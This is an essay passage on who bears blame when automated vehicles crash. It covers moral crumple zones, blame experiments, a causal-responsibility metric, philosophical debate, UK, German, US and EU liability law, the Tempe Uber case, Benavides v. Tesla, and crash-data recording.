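A remedy for one gap may not close another. If engineers could explain every decision the software made, they could answer the motorcyclist, but an explanation that takes months to produce would not have helped anyone prevent the crash. Fair blame does not always depend on such an explanation either. A manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, is to blame for that decision.

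### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people sometimes respond to a responsibility gap by blaming whoever was closest to the accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a *moral crumple zone* is a person with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

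One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

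Rules can produce the same result, as they do in aviation. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software flies it most of the time. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If she then fails to recover the aircraft, the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned is the pilot. The driver of a Level 3 car could be in the same position if the car meets every requirement for its takeover request.

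Moral crumple zones do not form after every failure. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had found the cause before the public heard of it. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene.

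The crash in Tempe fits this description. Within days, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the person in the driver's seat. The NTSB's preliminary report, which described the software's failures, came two months later.

Elish sets aside legal liability and writes about how the public perceives blame. A few well-known accidents cannot show how often people blame the wrong person, but experiments give a better idea.

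### What people think of the driver

In experiments that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. A primary driver drove the car, and a secondary driver could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. In some versions, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. In others, the secondary driver wrongly overrode a primary driver who had been driving well.

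When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. In an earlier version of the research, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents (2018)*, the machine in a fully autonomous car received an average blame score of about 76, apparently out of 100. Its score was significantly lower in every case where a human shared control.

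The presence of a second driver cannot explain this on its own, because a machine that shared control with another machine did not benefit in the same way. Participants also did not think machines were less competent than humans, and rated the two about equally. They assigned some blame even to people who had no part in the decision, such as the passenger in a fully autonomous car.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people blame a driver less when automation has reduced her abilities. Their participants recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash, but still held her primarily responsible. Telling the public about the limits of human attention may therefore not be enough to prevent unfair blame.

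One defence of the participants' judgement is that the driver chose to switch the system on and accepted the job of supervising it, so her responsibility might trace back to that choice, as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. But unlike a drunk driver, who knows what alcohol does, a buyer who has never heard of automation complacency doesn't know that she will probably supervise the system badly.

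Reading a short story also differs greatly from sitting on a jury, where people hear evidence for weeks and have to agree on a verdict. Awad and colleagues nevertheless worry that juries would react too weakly to faulty automation, and suggest that legislators may have to set the safety standards for shared control.

### Counting the options someone had left

If people's impressions are unreliable, a formula for who caused what might help. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed one in 2023, in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility in Multi-Agent Spatial Interactions*. Their idea is that one road user is causally responsible for another's situation to the extent that the first takes away the second's safe options. An action is feasible if it does not lead to a collision. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the responsibility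 of road user $i$ for the situation of road user $j$ is

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{n_{\text{expected}} - n_{\text{actual}}}{n_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{actual}}$ is the number of feasible actions $j$ has, given what $i$ did, and $n_{\text{expected}}$ is the number $j$ would have had if $i$ had behaved as people normally expect.

Suppose a cyclist can stop, ride on slowly, ride on fast, move left or move right. If the car behind her stays there, as expected, all five actions are safe. Instead, it passes close on her left and cuts in. Moving left or riding on at either speed would now cause a collision, which leaves two options:

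$$\text{FeAR}_{\text{car, cyclist}} = \frac{5-2}{5} = 0.6$$

A car that passed without cutting in and blocked only the move to the left would score 0.2. A car that gave her more options than expected would get a negative score.

The formula's result depends on what counts as expected behaviour, so part of the argument about blame becomes an argument about which baseline to use. The formula can also miss shared causes. If two cars each block the cyclist's move to the left, neither gets any score for it, because if only one had behaved as expected, the other would still have blocked the move.

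The formula also counts physically possible actions that a person could not carry out in time. A driver who looks up one second before a crash may have two feasible actions, braking and swerving, and be too slow for both. To judge blame, one would have to count only the actions an attentive person could have managed, using evidence such as the takeover experiments. The formula by itself measures causal responsibility, which may be high for someone who did nothing wrong.

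### Are the gaps a problem at all?

Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. Large organisations have long divided decisions among so many people that nobody deserves the blame for the result, and automation may just add another case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the problem is old, but argue that opaque software and longer chains of companies make it worse.

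Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous machines to bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same when a machine causes harm, provided the risk is as low as technology allows, both in total and for each person exposed to it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we already know what reasonable care requires. Engineers know fairly well what it means for a bridge, but it is still unsettled for a car whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users. If engineers decide what is feasible, they also set the standard for judging their own conduct. Courts have faced this problem in medicine, where they have tended to stop relying only on other doctors' opinions about whether a doctor was negligent.

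Daniel Tigard argues that there is never a responsibility gap. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, either people can trace the harm to a human, who is then responsible, or they cannot, and then it makes no sense to demand that somebody answer for it. This is logically neat, but in traffic a design decision is often the reason nobody suitable can be held responsible. For example, a company can decide not to monitor drivers or not to record why it chose a setting. Discussing responsibility gaps before a crash gives people a reason to decide differently.

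Other critics want a clearer concept of responsibility gaps. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* takes a more optimistic view and challenges the pessimists to make their case. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be (2025)* calls the existing concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating a lack of knowledge from a lack of control is useful for crashes. Better records can help an investigator who cannot find out who was responsible, but they do not help a driver who had responsibility without control.

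Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older one about how much "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, matter for responsibility. If they are right, no fact about cars will settle the dispute. An insurer's payment may satisfy someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about repairing damage, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a victim's resentment needs a proper target.

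Insurance and liability law can ensure that victims get money, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that compensation is not all that matters. Courts usually act only after provable harm, so a company whose reckless testing has not yet hurt anyone may face no claim. A rich company can also treat damages as a cost of doing business. These are good reasons not to rely on liability alone, but it can still be useful because the prospect of paying damages can make a manufacturer more careful.

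Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. He is concerned with *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and every option involves some wrong. Doctors with too few ventilators face such choices, as do people who decide in advance whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone. People may deny the conflict, leave the decision to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. A machine can make the decision without suffering, but Danaher thinks that handing it the decision spares people that suffering only if they stop looking for someone to blame afterwards.

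He limits the argument to tragic choices where people have good reason to think that the machine is reliable and responds to the moral conflict. He recognises that companies could abuse the argument by blaming complicated software for decisions that benefit them. He therefore wants open discussion before anyone hands such a choice to a machine, and suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

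Critics reply that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for delegating it. Danaher answers that they can be blameless for delegating even if the machine's choice turns out badly, much as two parties can reasonably agree on an arbitrator and then dislike the ruling. This is convincing for dilemmas, but few automated vehicle crashes involve one. Nobody in Tempe had to choose between two lives, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome a responsibility gap there.

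He also suggests that a machine's trade-offs may sometimes be better left opaque. On public roads, that would conflict with public accountability, because a city cannot object to how cars weigh a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time if it cannot find out how they do it.

### Does the law ask the right person?

One way to compare legal systems is to ask whether each duty falls on a person who can carry it out. If the person cannot, the law either punishes people unfairly or assigns a duty that protects nobody.

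| Legal design | Who has the main duty | Are they able to discharge it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver liability at Level 2 | The supervising driver | Partly: she can put away her phone, but cannot reliably catch silent failures | The usual rule |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised company for the driving; the user for takeovers; a licensed operator if there is no user | Mostly, if takeover requests come early enough | Enacted; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
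| Germany's law on autonomous driving | The vehicle's keeper, through a technical supervisor | Yes for one stuck car, less clearly for a hundred | In force since 2021 |
| US state rules and product liability | Depends on the state; often the company behind the automation | Yes, though often only after a lawsuit | In force and changing |
| EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 | The manufacturer, including software makers | Yes: it controls the design and the updates | For products sold from 9 December 2026 |

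In *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) applied a similar test to three crashes: the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the crash in Tempe, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in May 2018. In each case, the company had told the person in the driver's seat to pay constant attention while software did the steering and braking. Calvert and colleagues concluded that these people could not properly fulfil this role, because research shows that people cannot be expected to stay engaged when they are only monitoring.

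That conclusion is too general to apply to a driver who watches television. Level 2 automation requires drivers to avoid distractions and to notice when the system fails, and the law could treat these duties separately. Anyone can avoid using a phone, and it is fair to punish drivers who don't. But after an hour of perfect driving, many attentive people cannot notice a silent failure within a second or two. A fairer law would hold drivers responsible for being distracted and manufacturers responsible for most cases where a driver doesn't notice a silent failure in time.

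The UK's Automated Vehicles Act separates duties in this way for cars that pass the legal test for self-driving. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive safely and lawfully without anyone monitoring it, to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide false safety information.

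The person who could take over driving is called the *user-in-charge*. While the self-driving feature is on, she is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or careless driving, because she isn't driving. She remains responsible for things she can control, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car asks her to take over, she loses her immunity once the time for doing so runs out. Whether that is fair depends on how much warning she gets and whether the car can stop safely without her.

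If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to look after it and respond to problems. Injured people do not need to work out which company was at fault, because under an earlier act from 2018 the car's insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money. None of this changes the position of a Level 2 driver. Nobody can claim the immunity for a car until the government authorises it under the new Act. In 2025 the government set a target of having the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

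Germany created the role of *technical supervisor* for Level 4 vehicles in 2021. The supervisor, who must be a person, can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve the manoeuvres it proposes when it gets stuck. Her duties are ones a person can carry out, because she doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. It must detect its own limits, stop safely and alert her.

The vehicle's keeper must ensure that the supervisor does her job. The keeper is also liable for injuries even when not at fault, up to €10 million per accident, twice the limit for ordinary cars. But the statute does not fix the number of vehicles per supervisor, so in a power cut like San Francisco's, one supervisor could have a clear legal duty towards more cars than she can help.

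In the United States, states decide who counts as the driver. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when the police enforce traffic law. In California, the police long had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a rule. Since July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, whose staff can change the software for the whole fleet. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

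Injured people in the United States usually rely on negligence and product liability. They can argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and a jury can divide the fault between driver and manufacturer. Such lawsuits can correct a law that requires too much of the driver, but only after a crash, and only for people who can afford years of litigation or find a lawyer willing to take the risk.

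The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring such claims. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control. Victims do not have to prove negligence. A court can presume that the product was defective if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

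EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules, which apply only to products placed on the market after that date. Nearly all cars now on European roads will therefore stay under the 1985 rules. The directive deals only with compensation and does not require anyone to explain a crash to the public.

### The prosecution of the Tempe operator

Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

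The settlement dealt with compensation quickly, but one employee bore all the criminal blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this follows from too narrow an idea of control. The operator controlled the car in the sense that it would have responded if she had braked. But Uber wanted to develop its technology by testing unfinished software on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed this because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the authorities share some moral blame, at least at first sight, and owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

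The operator was streaming a show, which she had a duty not to do and could have avoided, so it would be wrong to treat her purely as a moral crumple zone. If she had been watching the road and had reacted half a second too late, a conviction would have been much harder to justify.

The criticism is more convincing when it concerns those who were not prosecuted. Uber's managers could have put a second person in the car, reviewed the videos, or left Volvo's emergency braking on. They were able to carry out these duties, which would have taken much less constant effort than watching a road every evening. Criminal law makes it difficult to punish them because a prosecutor usually has to prove what a particular person knew and did. The NTSB's report therefore did more than the prosecution to establish what the company had done wrong.

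### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

McGee settled with the victims' side, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car had no defect. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla has to pay these sums:

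| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total, rounded | $243 million |

The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of the losses, which the jury valued at about $129 million. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million verdict. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

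CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* describes this as the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. McGee, by implication, bore the other two-thirds of the fault, but the jury decided that the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot helped make his inattention possible. The criminal case in Tempe could not divide fault in this way. The verdict also shows that jurors sometimes hold the company responsible when driver and car both fail, although a single verdict does not refute Awad and colleagues' experiments.

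In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending there when business groups filed briefs in July 2026.

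The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises one of those briefs, in which the Chamber and its allies ask the court to reject what they see as a new duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group that favours business, also asked the court to reverse the judgment. It argues that the punitive damages violate Florida law and due process because Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

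Under the Chamber's argument, a manufacturer only has to install features that are already standard, so the industry as a whole could avoid liability for leaving out a safeguard. Manufacturers can fairly answer that they need to know in advance what the law requires, and that a Miami jury is a poor substitute for a technical regulation. Detailed rules for driver monitoring would give them that certainty and protect drivers before a crash.

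The damages are also weaker evidence of what drivers can do than they seem. McGee could have met his duty, because he did not have to search for his phone while driving. The verdict does not settle what should happen when an attentive driver misses a failure that the system gives no warning of.

### What the car has to record

A court can divide fault only if it can find out what happened. In Tempe, the operator's steering switched the automation off 0.02 seconds before impact. A recorder that stored only the state of the system at the moment of the crash would have shown a human driving. To connect a crash to the right people, investigators need a sequence of events:

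| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every change between manual and automated driving, with the time | Who was driving, and for how long |
| Warnings and takeover requests | Whether the driver had a fair chance to act |
| Steering, braking and accelerator use | What the driver did |
| Readings from the gaze camera and the wheel | Whether she was attentive, and whether the car had detected that she wasn't |
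| Objects detected, how the software classified them, and the planned movement | What the software was responding to |
| Software and map versions | Whose design decisions applied at the time |
| Messages to and from remote staff, with delays | What an adviser could see and what she advised |

An ordinary *event data recorder* covers only a small part of this. It stores data such as speed, braking and seat belt use for a few seconds around a collision. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that lengthens the recorded period before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and raises the number of readings from 2 to 10 per second. Twenty seconds is long enough to capture most takeovers, but it could miss the start of a long distraction. A record of speed and braking also does not by itself show what the automation detected.

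The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a second recorder for Level 3 cars. It logs when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request, or begins an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. It has to hold at least 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months of use, but it does not have to store sensor data. The log can show that a driver took over, but it may not show whether she did so before or after the danger became unavoidable, because the recorded times need to be accurate only to within a second.

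Much more detailed data often exist, but the manufacturer controls them. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had told the plaintiffs in the Benavides case it did not have key data from the crash. A specialist they hired then recovered the data from the car's own computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. Plaintiffs who could not afford such a specialist would have had to do without the evidence. A law could require manufacturers to preserve the data after any serious crash and give investigators and both sides a copy in a readable format.

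More recording also reduces the driver's privacy. A gaze camera records everything she does in her seat, and insurers or the police may want the footage for purposes unrelated to a crash. The system could instead store only whether she was looking at the road, and delete that record after a short time unless there is a collision. This would preserve most of the evidence with less intrusion.

The tracing scores that the Delft researchers proposed depend on what people, including a car's designers, know and on whether they accept their responsibility. The car's recorder can capture neither. Investigators can learn from a log that the software suppressed braking for one second, but they need the company's own records of its decisions to find out who chose that delay, what tests they had seen and who approved it.
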